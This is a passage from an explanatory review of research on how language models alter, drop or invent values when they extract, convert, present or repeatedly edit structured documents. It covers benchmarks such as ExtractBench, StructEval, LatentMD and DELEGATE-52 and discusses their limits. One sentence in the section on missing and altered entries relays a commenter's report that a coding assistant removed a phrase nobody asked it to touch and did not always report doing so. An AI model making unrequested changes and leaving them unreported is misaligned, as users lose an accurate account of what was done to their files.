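  "/html/body/ul/li[1]": "Capacity: 1.7 litres",
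  "/html/body/ul/li[2]": "Usually dispatched in 3 to 5 days"
}
```

Kim and colleagues scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of predicted records that are right with the share of true records the model found. Scores run from 0 to 1, and partly correct records earned partial credit.

| Input | Average length in tokens | Pages with an invalid record | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slimmed HTML | 86,084 | 91% | 0.10 |
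| Nested JSON | 34,107 | 60% | 0.40 |
| Flat list | 116,698 | 3% | 0.96 |

The flat list worked best even though it was the longest input. It contains every path in full, so the model only has to choose the right ones and copy them. With HTML, the model has to work out each path by following the tags down the tree and counting similar elements. If it miscounts, the path may lead to the wrong element or to none.

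Kim and colleagues' hallucination rate is the share of pages for which at least one predicted record has paths that point to no element on the page. The model's answer contained only paths, so it could not invent a price or a product name. A path to a real but wrong element lowers F1 and does not count as a hallucination. The 91% rate therefore does not show how often a model would invent a price when asked to extract prices from HTML.

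Counting whole pages also makes the rate look high. The pages averaged about 75 records. If every page had 75 and errors were independent, errors in 3.2% of records would affect 91% of pages. The F1 of 0.10 is better evidence that the model did badly with HTML. The study used one preview model from early 2025, so newer models may be better at working out paths.

### Large schemas and long documents

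*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on much larger extraction tasks. Its 35 PDFs included CVs, loan agreements and company reports, and contained 12,867 values to extract. The schema for company reports had 369 fields, and no model produced a valid record for any of the seven reports.

Across all documents, 51% of outputs were valid and only 4.6% of fields passed. The pass rate depends heavily on the company reports, which accounted for 84% of the fields scored. Without them, it was 28%. Among valid outputs, the pass rate was 73%, although those outputs probably came from easier documents.

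Most of this failure had little to do with hallucination. Of the 103 invalid outputs, 41 were empty and 31 had an extra comma that strict JSON does not allow. Another 20 came from Claude's 100-page limit on PDFs, and the other 11 exceeded input or output length limits. A program could remove many of the extra commas without changing any values. Ferguson and colleagues also found that the length of the required output predicted failure better than the length of the document did. The loan agreements averaged 137 pages but had only 13 fields to extract, and the models that accepted them extracted those fields fairly well.

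The providers' own versions of constrained decoding, which should have prevented the comma errors, reduced the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%. All three providers rejected the schema for CVs because their systems support only some features of JSON Schema. The effect on the other documents varied, with GPT-5's pass rate on loan agreements falling from 87% to 70% and GPT-5.2's on research papers rising from 6% to 51%. Constrained decoding therefore guarantees valid JSON only if the provider accepts the schema and the model has enough room to finish its output.

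Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026), in *ExtractBench*, a separate benchmark with the same name, give results for newer systems. They tested models available in July 2026 on 370 business documents, scoring values with F1. The table shows the results as percentages:

| System | All documents | Up to 10 pages | Over 50 pages | Dense documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 95.6 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 95.5 |
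| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 78.9 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 87.3 | 93.1 | 26.8 | 93.1 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 90.1 | 88.1 | 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8 | 87.9 | 27.9 | 80.5 |

Codex and Claude Code are coding agents, which can write programs to process a document and then check the results. Qwen and Gemini had to produce the whole output in one response, and their scores fell sharply on long documents. Gemini scored 1.5% on tables with more than 1,000 rows. The scores fell mainly because the models left out whole records, rather than misreading them.

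Dense forms, with many labels, boxes and blanks, have a different problem. Zhang and colleagues describe the typical error as inventing a value for a blank field. Their scores combine these inventions with other mistakes, so they do not show how common each one is. The company behind the benchmark also makes LlamaExtract, which ranked first on it.

### When the answer key is wrong

All these scores depend on an answer key, which may itself contain errors. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, checked public extraction benchmarks with software from their company, Cleanlab. They reported that every benchmark they examined was full of wrong or inconsistent answers. But they gave examples instead of an error rate, and Cleanlab sells tools for finding such errors, so the claim needs independent support.

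Barali and Paudel cleaned the answer lists of existing datasets before using them. In 24% of their documents, the cleaned list had a different number of items from the original. Some of these changes settled ambiguous cases, such as whether a request phrased twice counts once or twice, rather than correcting mistakes.

Benchmarks for related tasks also contain errors. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found wrongly extracted values and unanswerable questions in the answer key to a set of medical calculations. In one case, the key seems to have used a patient's haemoglobin level as their albumin level. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the examples it checked from two datasets that convert sentences into formal logic. Correcting the errors raised models' accuracy by 11 to 23 points.

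These audits suggest that flawed answer keys are probably common, but they don't establish a typical error rate for extraction. Some also look for errors where they are easiest to find. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents, started with questions where one system's confident answer had been marked wrong. The paper acknowledges that this leaves the overall error rate unknown.

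Errors in the answer key usually make good models look worse. If 3% of the key's values are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and small differences between the best models mean little. Singh and colleagues estimated that about 3% of their text records still had errors before a final round of corrections, far too few to explain a value accuracy of 83%. Errors in the key can also make models look better. For part of their key, Zhang and colleagues accepted values on which several extraction systems agreed. If all the systems made the same mistake, that mistake would enter the key and count as correct.

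Goh and Mueller also released four datasets with new or corrected answer keys. On financial texts, GPT-5 got 94.9% of fields right but got every field right in only 70% of records, close to the rate expected if errors in the seven fields were independent. On insurance claims, all five models they tested, from the small GPT-4.1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, got between 75% and 77.5% of fields right. Such similar scores from different models may mean that the remaining errors come partly from the answer key, the schema or the scoring.

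## What goes wrong when structured data is rewritten in another format or as text?

Extraction scores are hard to interpret partly because people can disagree about what a document says. A table or JSON record leaves much less room for disagreement. Every value has a name and a place, so a program can compare the output with the source value by value. Any difference is an error, apart from harmless changes of notation such as "2.30 pm" for "14:30".

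### Presenting a list of flights

Many chatbots answer questions about live data by calling a *tool*, a program that searches a database and returns structured records. The model then writes out the records for the user. In *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, Hoang tested this last step in a commercial travel assistant run by AwardWise, Hoang's employer.

Hoang saved the results of 50 real flight searches, then gave the model each list with a fixed instruction to present it. Hoang tested each list in four ways, for a total of 200 trials. In three of the four, the model wrote out the list itself, as Markdown (plain text with symbols for headings, tables and so on), as a block of JSON, or as JSON that had to match a schema.

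On average, the format made almost no difference. By Hoang's measure, 11% to 13% of cells had errors in each of the three formats. The errors included wrong times, abbreviated names and missing rows, and no error message appeared. Requiring a schema did not help on average, which fits the evidence on constrained decoding in the previous section.

Hoang's scoring gives a list zero if it has the wrong number of rows, however many of its values are right, so these percentages don't mean that one time or price in eight was wrong. If 44 of 50 lists were perfect and the other six had each lost one row, the corruption rate would be 12% even though every value shown was correct. The rule is reasonable because travellers never learn about a flight that the list leaves out, but it counts omissions together with altered values.

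The formats did behave differently on the longest lists, where Hoang describes three outcomes:

- The list stopped early without warning, so it looked complete but was not.
- The answer exceeded the limit for streaming text to the user, and the connection dropped every time.
- The JSON with a schema arrived, but took 1.5 times as long.

Hoang calls all three "failure modes", although the last one was only slow.

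In the fourth arrangement, software sent the list of records straight to the user's screen, and the model wrote only the text alongside it. The software used Server-Sent Events, a standard way for a server to push data to a web page. Hoang reports 100% fidelity "by construction". The test compared the saved records with a copy made by ordinary software, so the result would have been the same with any model. This arrangement was also 3.8 times faster than Markdown. The guarantee covers only the records, so the model could still make a false statement about them in its text.

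### Longer tables, fewer correct answers

*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) tested a harder task, in which users also narrow down the results. For six routes, Gemini 2.5 Flash received the first 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 rows of the saved results and a request for "only afternoon departures". In one design, the model read the table and wrote out the matching rows. In the other, it only translated the request into a filter setting, and software applied the filter and displayed the rows. An answer passed only if it had the right number of rows and every value Hoang compared was correct.

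| Rows in the table | Model wrote the rows | Software delivered the rows |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 100% |
| 10 | 72% | 100% |
| 25 | 44% | 100% |
| 50 | 39% | 100% |
| 100 | 6% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from 18 runs. Every larger table began with the same rows as the smaller ones, which is good evidence that size caused the decline. But the model had to select rows as well as copy them, so the percentages don't measure copying alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, was accurate on longer tables. In six runs at each size on one route, it was always right up to 25 rows, but only 67% of the time at 100 rows and 50% at 198.

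Most of the wrong answers listed only real flights. Hoang examined 99 failures from a related test with tables of 4 to 194 rows, and in 96 of them the model listed real flights but the wrong set of them. In one case, it listed 55 flights when it should have listed 74. Less often, the model garbled a flight number in an otherwise real list, for example by changing "BR62" to "BR68". This happened in 25 of 943 answers.

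Whole tables of invented flights appeared only when the model had not received the data it needed. In one conversation, the search never ran. When the user asked for flights under 10,800 points, the model listed BA234 for 10,000 points and VS123 for 9,500, but neither was in the saved results. The assistant's instructions at the time included examples that encouraged it to answer without searching. Fixing those instructions made the model invent flights much less often, but it still dropped rows from long tables. A developer who sees a wrong list would need to know whether the model invented flights or dropped rows, because better instructions helped only with the first problem.

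In 24 longer, scripted conversations, the software design answered 92.3% of follow-up requests correctly, compared with 45.7% when the model wrote the rows. Most of the software design's 26 failures happened because the model chose the wrong filter, so the user saw accurate details of the wrong flights.

### Converting one format into another

Some conversions are difficult because one format can represent distinctions that the other can't. In the kettle's JSON record, the capacity is the number 1.7 and the missing weight is null. CSV, which stores a table as lines of text with commas between the cells, has no separate types for numbers or nulls. An empty weight cell could mean that the page gave no weight or that someone forgot to enter it. A converter needs a rule for such cases, and a model without one has to guess.

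*StructEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models convert structured data between formats and generate it from a description. The benchmark has 44 types of task and 18 formats, including JSON, CSV, YAML and HTML. Models did better at converting existing data than at generating it from a description, and better at text-only structures than at code that had to produce a correct picture or page. The average score for o1-mini, then one of the best models, was 75.58 out of 100, and open models scored about 10 points lower.

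That score is an average over generation and conversion, and it combines several measures, so it does not mean that o1-mini changed a quarter of the values it converted. The syntax score is 1 if a parser accepts the output or the software can display it, and 0 otherwise. The keyword score depends on whether required field names and values appear at particular places in the structure. For visual formats, there are also questions about the displayed result.

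The keyword score should catch a changed price if the price is on its list of required items, but it cannot detect an added value. If a model converted the kettle record to YAML and added `colour: silver`, the output would still contain everything on the list. A test of faithful conversion also has to check that every value in the output came from the source.

Similarity scores are weaker still. In *FMBench*, Wang, Zhou and Ding (2026) had small models reformat documents as Markdown while keeping all the content in its original order. They measured preservation with BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts. The score can be high for a long document in which one digit has changed, because nearly all the words still match, so the average can improve while such errors remain.

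### Correct text in a broken wrapper

A formatting error can cut off part of a document even when the model writes every word correctly. In Markdown, a line of three backticks opens a code block and another closes it. Models often put a whole Markdown file inside such a block so that the user can copy it. If the file contains its own code examples, the first line meant to close an example closes the outer block instead, and the rest of the file falls outside it.

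Lee and Kang (2026), in *LatentMD*, give an example from Claude Opus 4.5. A user had asked for a four-slide presentation about bit masks, a programming technique, as a Markdown file. The answer went wrong as follows:

| Part of the answer | What it was for | How Markdown treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Three backticks and "markdown" | Opening the file | Opens a block |
| Three backticks and "c" | Opening an example in the language C | Ordinary text, because a block is already open |
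| Three backticks alone | Closing the example | Closes the file |
| The remaining slides | Content of the file | Headings, lists and other text on the page |
| Three backticks at the end | Closing the file | Opens a new block |

The result still looked like a plausible presentation on the screen, but a program that extracted the first block got only about half of the slides, and the last slide it extracted stopped in the middle of its code example. The answer ended by telling the user to save the file. A user who did so would have an incomplete file, although the model had written all of the missing text.

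Lee and Kang ran about 37,600 tests on nine models. In the main part of the benchmark, 38.0% of answers had correct content but broken boundaries. "Correct content" means only that the answer had at least two headings, a code block in the right language and the required number of examples. They did not check whether its statements were true or matched a source.

The 38% is also an average over prompts designed to cause errors. A third of them required the model to wrap its whole answer in a block, and 95.5% of those answers had broken boundaries. When the prompt did not mention a wrapper, 36.9% of answers had correct content but broken boundaries, largely because many older models added a wrapper anyway. Newer models rarely did so on these prompts. Their overall rates ranged from 10.3% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 31.4% for Claude Opus 4.5.

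Real requests produced far fewer faults. Lee and Kang took 248 requests for Markdown documents from public chat logs and gave them to 16 models. Only 2.0% of the answers had broken boundaries, but the rate was 17.5% when the model had added a wrapper and 0.8% when it had not. The low overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks for a complete Markdown file ready to copy.

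These faults usually do damage. In the most common type, the wrapper has no more backticks than the markers inside it. Standard software displayed 94% of such answers incorrectly, and four display programs gave almost identical results. Even a carefully written extraction program cut off some of the code in 99.7% of them. A wrapper of four backticks would have prevented the fault in the slides, because a line of three cannot close it.

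JSON avoids this problem because its opening and closing brackets are different characters. All 16 models produced valid JSON in every test, at every nesting depth.

### The same facts in a different file

The format of the input also matters. In *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put the same facts into plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV files and uploaded them to document services from OpenAI (GPT-4o), Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and Alibaba (Qwen-Long). They tested 1,000 cases, including medical exam questions and credit-card records, and ran each file three times on each service, for a total of 48,000 runs.

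In 41% of comparisons, at least one format led to a different decision from the others. The services also had to list the evidence for each decision, and the listed evidence changed substantially in 25% of comparisons. In about a third of those cases the decision stayed the same, so someone checking only the decisions would have missed the change.

One credit-card record described a 50-year-old married man with one late payment in six months. Google's service predicted that he would default when it was given the record as a Markdown file, and cited the late payment and his balance. It predicted that he would not default when it was given the JSON file, and cited evidence that included his age, sex and marital status. A check for invented facts would not reveal the error, because everything the service cited could have been copied accurately from the record and the error was in what it treated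 as important.

Some of the disagreement would have occurred without any change of format, because the services did not always give the same answer to the same file. But random variation is unlikely to explain most of it. On the two sets of questions with agreed answers, about 44% of comparisons were inconsistent, and taking the majority answer from three runs reduced this by only 7 percentage points. Average accuracy on a set of healthcare records was also lower with CSV (68%) than with plain text (93%), and accuracy for Alibaba's service fell by 56 points.

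The cause may be the software that each service uses to read files and prepare text for the model, rather than the model itself. That software may have treated CSV differently. Zhang and colleagues tested the complete services, so they cannot separate the software's effect from the model's. Their results apply to someone uploading a spreadsheet to one of these products, but they don't show that a model reads comma-separated data less accurately than sentences. The models they tested are also at least a generation behind the current ones.

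### Turning data into sentences

When a model describes data in prose, it can leave out values, add comments and combine figures. FaithJudge tests this with business descriptions, which Llama 3.1 8B often got wrong. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar task, in which four small open-weight models had to answer a user from data that a tool had returned.

Other models judged the 9,163 answers and identified 2,155 as faulty, or about 24%. The true share is uncertain because a third judge reviewed only a sample of the cases on which the first two disagreed. The faulty answers divide as follows:

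| Main fault | Share of faulty answers |
|---|---|
| Left out information that the question required | 32.7% |
| Added information that the data did not support | 29.8% |
| Mentioned an action that no available tool could perform | 23.3% |
| Contradicted the data | 14.2% |

Two-thirds of the faulty answers contained hallucinations, and the rest were omissions. Contradictions were the main fault in only about 3% of all answers, but each answer received only one label, so some contradictions may not have been counted. These small models included too little or too much information more often than they reported a wrong value.

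Totals and comparisons need a separate check because the model has to work them out from several values. In Hoang's tests, one answer gave a total of 12 flights but listed 11, and another gave a total of 19 but listed 18. Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes gave the correct total, such as "Found 48 award flights", but left out the list.

A comparison can be wrong even if every figure in it is right. *Simulating multiple human perspectives in socio-ecological systems using large language models (2025)* describes a simulation of policymaking in which a model had to report whether policies had met their goals. The model compared the goals with averages over the whole period, although it had not been instructed to. Suppose a policy aimed to raise output to 100 by its third year, and output was 60, 80 and then 100. The policy met its goal, but a model that compared the goal with the average of 80 would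 report a failure.

In the same simulation, an AI assistant suggested writing that the meat supply had shown "significant fluctuations observed over the years". This was inaccurate, but the person writing the report left it in. The sentence contained no number to compare with the table, so checking it would have meant looking at each year's supply and deciding how much change counts as significant.

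## Do errors build up when a model edits the same document repeatedly?

The copying tests measured a single pass. But people often ask a model to edit the same document many times, to add a column, reorder the sections or merge two lists, and each output becomes the source for the next edit. If the model changes a price by mistake in the first edit, it can copy its source accurately in every later one and still return the wrong price.

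*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) ran texts through chains of machine translation and found that distortion built up along the chain. Stricter prompts reduced the distortion, as did controlling the temperature (how readily the model picks less likely tokens), but neither stopped it.

It is hard to tell how much of the original survives such a chain, because a text has many acceptable translations. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses tasks with a definite right answer. The paper tests 19 models on its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which has 310 work environments across 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually 5 to 10 editing tasks, and one to five related files that the tasks don't need.

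### The round trip

A *round trip* is a transformation followed by its inverse, which should return the original document. One of the benchmark's documents is an accounting ledger. The first instruction tells the model to split the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, and the second tells it to merge the files again. Here is an invented ledger with four entries:

| Date | Item | Category | Amount |
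|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Printer paper | Office | £18.40 |
| 5 March | Train to Leeds | Travel | £62.00 |
| 9 March | Postage | Office | £7.15 |
| 11 March | Hotel | Travel | £94.00 |

The split should produce an office file and a travel file with two entries each, and the merge should restore the table above. If the postage is missing from the merged ledger, or costs £71.50, the model has made a mistake in one of the two steps. This check doesn't require anyone to write out the correct office and travel files, so it avoids the faulty answer keys that affect extraction benchmarks.

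Some edits destroy information. Sorting the ledger by amount, for example, would lose the original order, so the instructions for such tasks have the model record the order in an extra file. The model is never told that a later edit will reverse the change. Each edit runs in a new session, in which the model receives the current document but not the original, so it cannot look up what it has lost.

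Laban and colleagues chained ten round trips together, using different tasks from the same environment. If s₀ is the original document and M(d; x) is the model's output for document d and instruction x, round trip i produces:

sᵢ = M(M(sᵢ₋₁; forward editᵢ); backward editᵢ)

The score RS@k compares the document after k edits with the original, rather than with the previous version:

RS@2i = similarity(s₀, sᵢ)

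RS@2 is therefore the score after one round trip, and RS@20 is the score after ten.

To calculate the similarity, Laban and colleagues wrote a parser for each field that breaks a document into parts, such as ledger entries or a recipe's ingredients and steps. A second program compares these with the parts of the original. Extra spaces and different quotation marks don't lower the score. Every original had to score exactly 100% against itself, and a copy with K of its N parts removed had to score at most 1 − K/N. The ledger above could score at most 75% if the postage were missing.

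Each parser weights mistakes differently, and the score falls for lost entries, changed order and broken syntax as well as for invented content. A score of 75% therefore does not mean that a quarter of the words are wrong or that the hallucination rate is 25%.

### Scores after 2 and 20 edits

The table shows the scores for six of the models. The last column shows how much of the document would be left after 20 edits if every round trip preserved the same share as the first.

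| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 66.1% | 47% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 60.5% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 49.5% | 31% |

The three best models lost 25 points on average. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a clarification of the paper that Microsoft published in May 2026, puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34%, which matches the range from Gemini 3.1 Pro to GPT-5.2.

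Errors build up, but more slowly than they would if every round trip removed the same share of what was left. GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% of its score in the first round trip. At that rate it would have scored about 56% after ten (0.943¹⁰), but it scored 71.5%. This is partly because documents differ in how much they lose. If half of them lost nothing and the other half lost 11.4% in every round trip, the average would be 94.3% after one round trip, as for GPT-5.4, but 65% after ten. Another reason is that an entry that has already disappeared can't disappear again.

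Errors also build up less when a model repeats the same task than when the tasks vary. An environment with five tasks uses each of them twice in ten round trips. Laban and colleagues also ran chains that repeated a single task ten times, using one environment from each of 50 fields. GPT-5.4 finished these at 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when the tasks varied. The other three models they tested showed similar gaps. A model that repeats one edit seems to do most of its damage early and then settle into a fairly stable cycle, while each new kind of edit brings new mistakes.

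When the chain was extended to 100 edits by repeating the existing tasks, all four models tested kept losing content, although the losses became smaller as the chain went on. GPT-5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 edits to 58.7% after 100.

### A few large failures

Individual documents deteriorated mostly in large drops, not little by little as the averages suggest. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a *critical failure* if it lowers the score by at least ten points. These failures account for 81% of the total loss for GPT-5.4 and 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In most other round trips, these models returned the document almost intact.

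| Model | Chains with a critical failure after 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 14.9% | 71.5% |

Critical failures lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 26.4 points per chain. Only 55.2% of its chains had one, so the affected documents lost about 48 points each to these failures alone. The same calculation gives about 50 points for Gemini. A user of either model is therefore likely to get a document that is either nearly right or badly damaged, and few documents score near the average of 70% or 80%.

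If every round trip had carried the same 13.9% risk as the first, 78% of GPT-5.4's chains would have had a critical failure by the end. The actual share was lower, which suggests that failures are concentrated in particular documents and tasks, much as copying errors cluster at ambiguous points. A short test can miss large differences between models. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 had almost the same failure rate after one round trip, but their rates were 16 percentage points apart by the tenth.

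Some of these failures may each come from a single mistake. If a parser divides a document into ten parts or fewer, losing one part takes at least ten points off the score. The share of "critical" failures therefore depends partly on how finely each parser divides its documents.

### Missing entries and altered entries

Laban and colleagues also separated missing content from wrong content in 38 of the fields. They first calculated *coverage*, the number of parts in the model's version divided by the number in the original, with a maximum of 1. For a score s between 0 and 1, they then split the loss in two:

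deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − s

If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90 and scores 75%, deletion accounts for 10 points of the loss and corruption for 15.

Deletion caused 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, two of the weaker models, but 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The count can miss deletions, because a ledger that loses one entry and gains a duplicate of another still has the right number of entries. In a separate analysis of labelled failures, deletion made up 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o, a smaller difference in the same direction.

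The stronger models' mistakes are harder to notice. A few wrong amounts in a ledger with the right number of entries are less obvious than a ledger that has shrunk from four pages to three. In a similar case involving prose, a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, said that a coding assistant kept removing a rude phrase from a project's introductory file whenever it edited the file for another reason, and did not always report the change.

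### Document length, irrelevant files and type of work

Laban and colleagues tested the effect of length by cutting five long documents down to several sizes and giving GPT-5.4 the same tasks at each size. With 1,000-token documents, its score fell from 97.3% after 2 edits to 91.4% after 20. With 10,000-token documents, it fell from 90.1% to 59.9%. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after 2 edits and 3.6 points after 20.

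The paper concludes that length and the number of edits multiply each other's effects, but simple repetition would also widen the gap. If documents of each size had kept losing the same share in every round trip as in the first, the gap would have grown from 7 points to 41. It actually grew to 32. The figures are also rough, because there were only five documents at each size, and the 6,000-token versions scored higher after one round trip than the 1,000-token ones.

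Irrelevant files did more harm as the number of edits grew. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after 2 edits and by 6.3 points after 20. All four models in this comparison finished with higher scores when given only the document they had to edit.

The damage also varied by type of document. Microsoft reports an average loss of less than 1% for Python programs. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, scientific and engineering documents averaged 97.3%, while everyday documents, such as calendars, averaged 89.9%. Documents that read like ordinary prose were damaged more than those full of numbers and symbols.

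Models also edited repetitive documents more accurately than varied ones, which seems to contradict the copying tests, where repetition caused errors. But some of the copying tests consisted almost entirely of repeated text, while on average only 3% to 7% of the five-word sequences in DELEGATE-52's documents occurred more than once. The more repetitive documents were also more likely to be code or scientific data, so their strict formats may explain the result.

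Tasks that involved splitting and merging, as with the ledger, or sorting items into classes scored slightly lower than tasks that changed short pieces of text in place. The analysis covered only GPT-5.2. The number of kinds of operation in a task had a clearer effect, with average scores falling from 94.0% for one kind to 82.6% for five.

### Would a simpler comparison have caught the damage?

Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues checked whether general measures could replace them. They rescored 9,851 results from the main test with several such measures. These included counting changed characters, measuring shared word sequences, comparing meaning with BERTScore and similar tools, and having a language model rate how equivalent the two documents were from 0 to 100.

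Laban and colleagues compared the methods using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the documents in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. GPT-5.4, as the LLM judge, had the highest correlation, at 0.63. This fell to 0.47 when they excluded documents whose length had changed by more than 20%, which any method can detect. On the harder cases that remained, simple text comparisons scored about 0.40 and BERTScore 0.28, although BERTScore was at a disadvantage because it read only the first 512 tokens.

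The methods also made different mistakes. Character and word comparisons often lowered scores for harmless changes, while the judges and the tools that compare meaning tended to give high scores to documents that looked much like the original but contained serious errors. The second mistake is more dangerous for anyone relying on the scores.

This comparison assumes that the parsers are correct, but a low correlation shows only that two measures disagree, not which is right. Laban and colleagues report that when they inspected low-scoring documents, they consistently found real losses, which supports the parsers' scores. They acknowledge, though, that the parsers must miss some kinds of damage. They tested the judge only on overall ratings, and a judge that had to list every difference between the two documents might do better.

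### Limits of the test

A round trip works only for edits that someone can undo. The benchmark therefore leaves out summarising, deleting a section and rewriting a letter in a friendlier tone, and its results don't directly measure how well models do those things. It also can't show whether the forward or the backward edit caused an error.

A model could score 100% by returning the document unchanged. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 edits from the test. In 93.8% of them, the model had attempted all or part of the task, so returning documents unchanged does not explain the scores. But 16.7% were only partial attempts, which are probably easier to reverse, so the scores may be slightly too high.

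Other features of the test make it harsher than everyday use. Nobody checked the document between edits or pointed out mistakes for the model to correct. Microsoft describes the benchmark as a stress test of work with little human checking, and says current products can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. This is plausible, since a user who caught a critical failure could go back to the previous version. However, Microsoft's clarification gives no measurements from such products, and the company sells AI tools for editing documents.

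The tasks are also larger than many real requests. Laban and colleagues chose edits that transform existing content, and ruled out tasks that only add something at the end. Someone who asks a model to correct one date each week faces a different risk. But many real documents are much longer than 5,000 tokens, and real instructions are often vaguer than the benchmark's.

The study has no human baseline either, as another commenter on Hacker News pointed out. An accountant who split and merged a ledger ten times would probably make some mistakes, but would normally use a spreadsheet's sort and filter functions instead of retyping the entries.

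### Did tools help?

In the main test, each model had to write out the edited files in full. In a second test, Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python programs. All four did worse with the tools, even though they could move data with a program and ignore the irrelevant files. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 scored about 3 points lower than without tools, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 scored 8 to 9 points lower.

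Willison criticised this test in Hacker News' *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a discussion of the paper. The test provided tools for reading and writing whole files, so a model using them had to reproduce even the text it wasn't changing. It didn't provide a command for replacing one passage and leaving the rest of the file alone, which coding assistants usually have. Willison acknowledged that a model could make the same kind of edit with a Python program. GPT-5.4 used programs in roughly half of its runs, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the losses.

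Laban and colleagues call their setup basic, and Microsoft says it does not represent products built for particular kinds of work. So the result is good evidence that simply adding file and programming tools does not solve the problem, but weak evidence about the best tools available.

Some replies to Willison were sceptical. One developer of coding tools doubted that replacing passages was any more accurate than rewriting the file. A second commenter agreed, and suggested that coding assistants replace passages mainly for speed and cost. A third reported that Claude Code lost comments when it moved part of a program to another file. Replacing passages protects the rest of a contract when one clause changes, but it is less suited to splitting a ledger by category, because every entry moves.

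Later studies have tested more specialised tools, though not on DELEGATE-52. *EditPPT* (2026) tested a slide-editing system that first identified the objects to change, then used a fixed set of tools and checked the result. The system preserved the other content well with five models, and the checking step helped it recover from damaging edits. The study did not compare the fixed tools with programs that the model writes for itself, so it is unknown how much of the benefit came from the fixed tools.

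*DocOps* (2026) tested agents on files in their native formats and found that performance still fell substantially when a task required the agent to keep track of many steps or preserve a file's structure. Editing tools can also introduce errors. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested edits on Python files that had changed slightly in the meantime. A method that accepts approximate matches silently failed on 2.3% of single edits and 39% of edits with several parts.

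*WordInferBench* (2026) measures preservation without a round trip. It compares an edited Word document with a correct version and scores the requested change separately from everything else. The document passes the second check only if the comparison finds no differences in the other parts it examines. This method can cover edits that can't be reversed, but someone has to prepare the correct version first.

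DELEGATE-52's scores are already somewhat dated. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7% after 20 edits, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. There do not seem to be any published scores for newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, or any independent replication of the original results. These newer models may well lose less than the models in the table, but a good score after one round trip would not be enough to show it.

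## Why do models depart from a text they have been given?

An invented weight, an old price instead of the current one and a missing ledger entry probably don't all have the same cause. Researchers have proposed four main explanations. A model may draw on what it learned in training instead of the source, its training examples may have taught it to add facts, its use of the source may weaken in long texts, and its training may have rewarded complete, confident answers. Several of these can contribute to one error, but the explanations make different predictions, so experiments can partly separate them.

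### Stored knowledge against the source

The regularities that a model learned from its training documents, often called its *stored knowledge*, usually help it to read a source. They can get in the way when the source contains something unusual. Suppose a museum's web page gives a closing time of 17:40. The model has written "17:", and the two serious candidates for the next token are "40", which the page supports, and "30", which is much more common on such pages. The log-odds lead d of the right token is the natural logarithm of its probability divided by its rival's, so:

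P("40") = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Suppose, for illustration, that "40" has a lead of 3, which gives it a probability of 95%. If a strong habit of writing "17:30" cuts the lead to 1, the probability falls to 73%. Software that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would then get the time wrong in about 27% of records instead of 5%. Software that always picks the most likely token would get the time right in both cases, but would get it wrong every time if the habit made "30" more likely than "40".

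If this explanation is right, errors should replace unusual values with usual ones, as when "Kwikboil" becomes "Quickboil". To test this, researchers alter a source so that it contradicts what the model would otherwise answer. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first asked each model the same questions in several wordings, without a source, to find its consistent answers. They then supplied passages that agreed with the answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, if a model answered that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction might say that Mars's gravity made them, and the absurd one that a dance party did.

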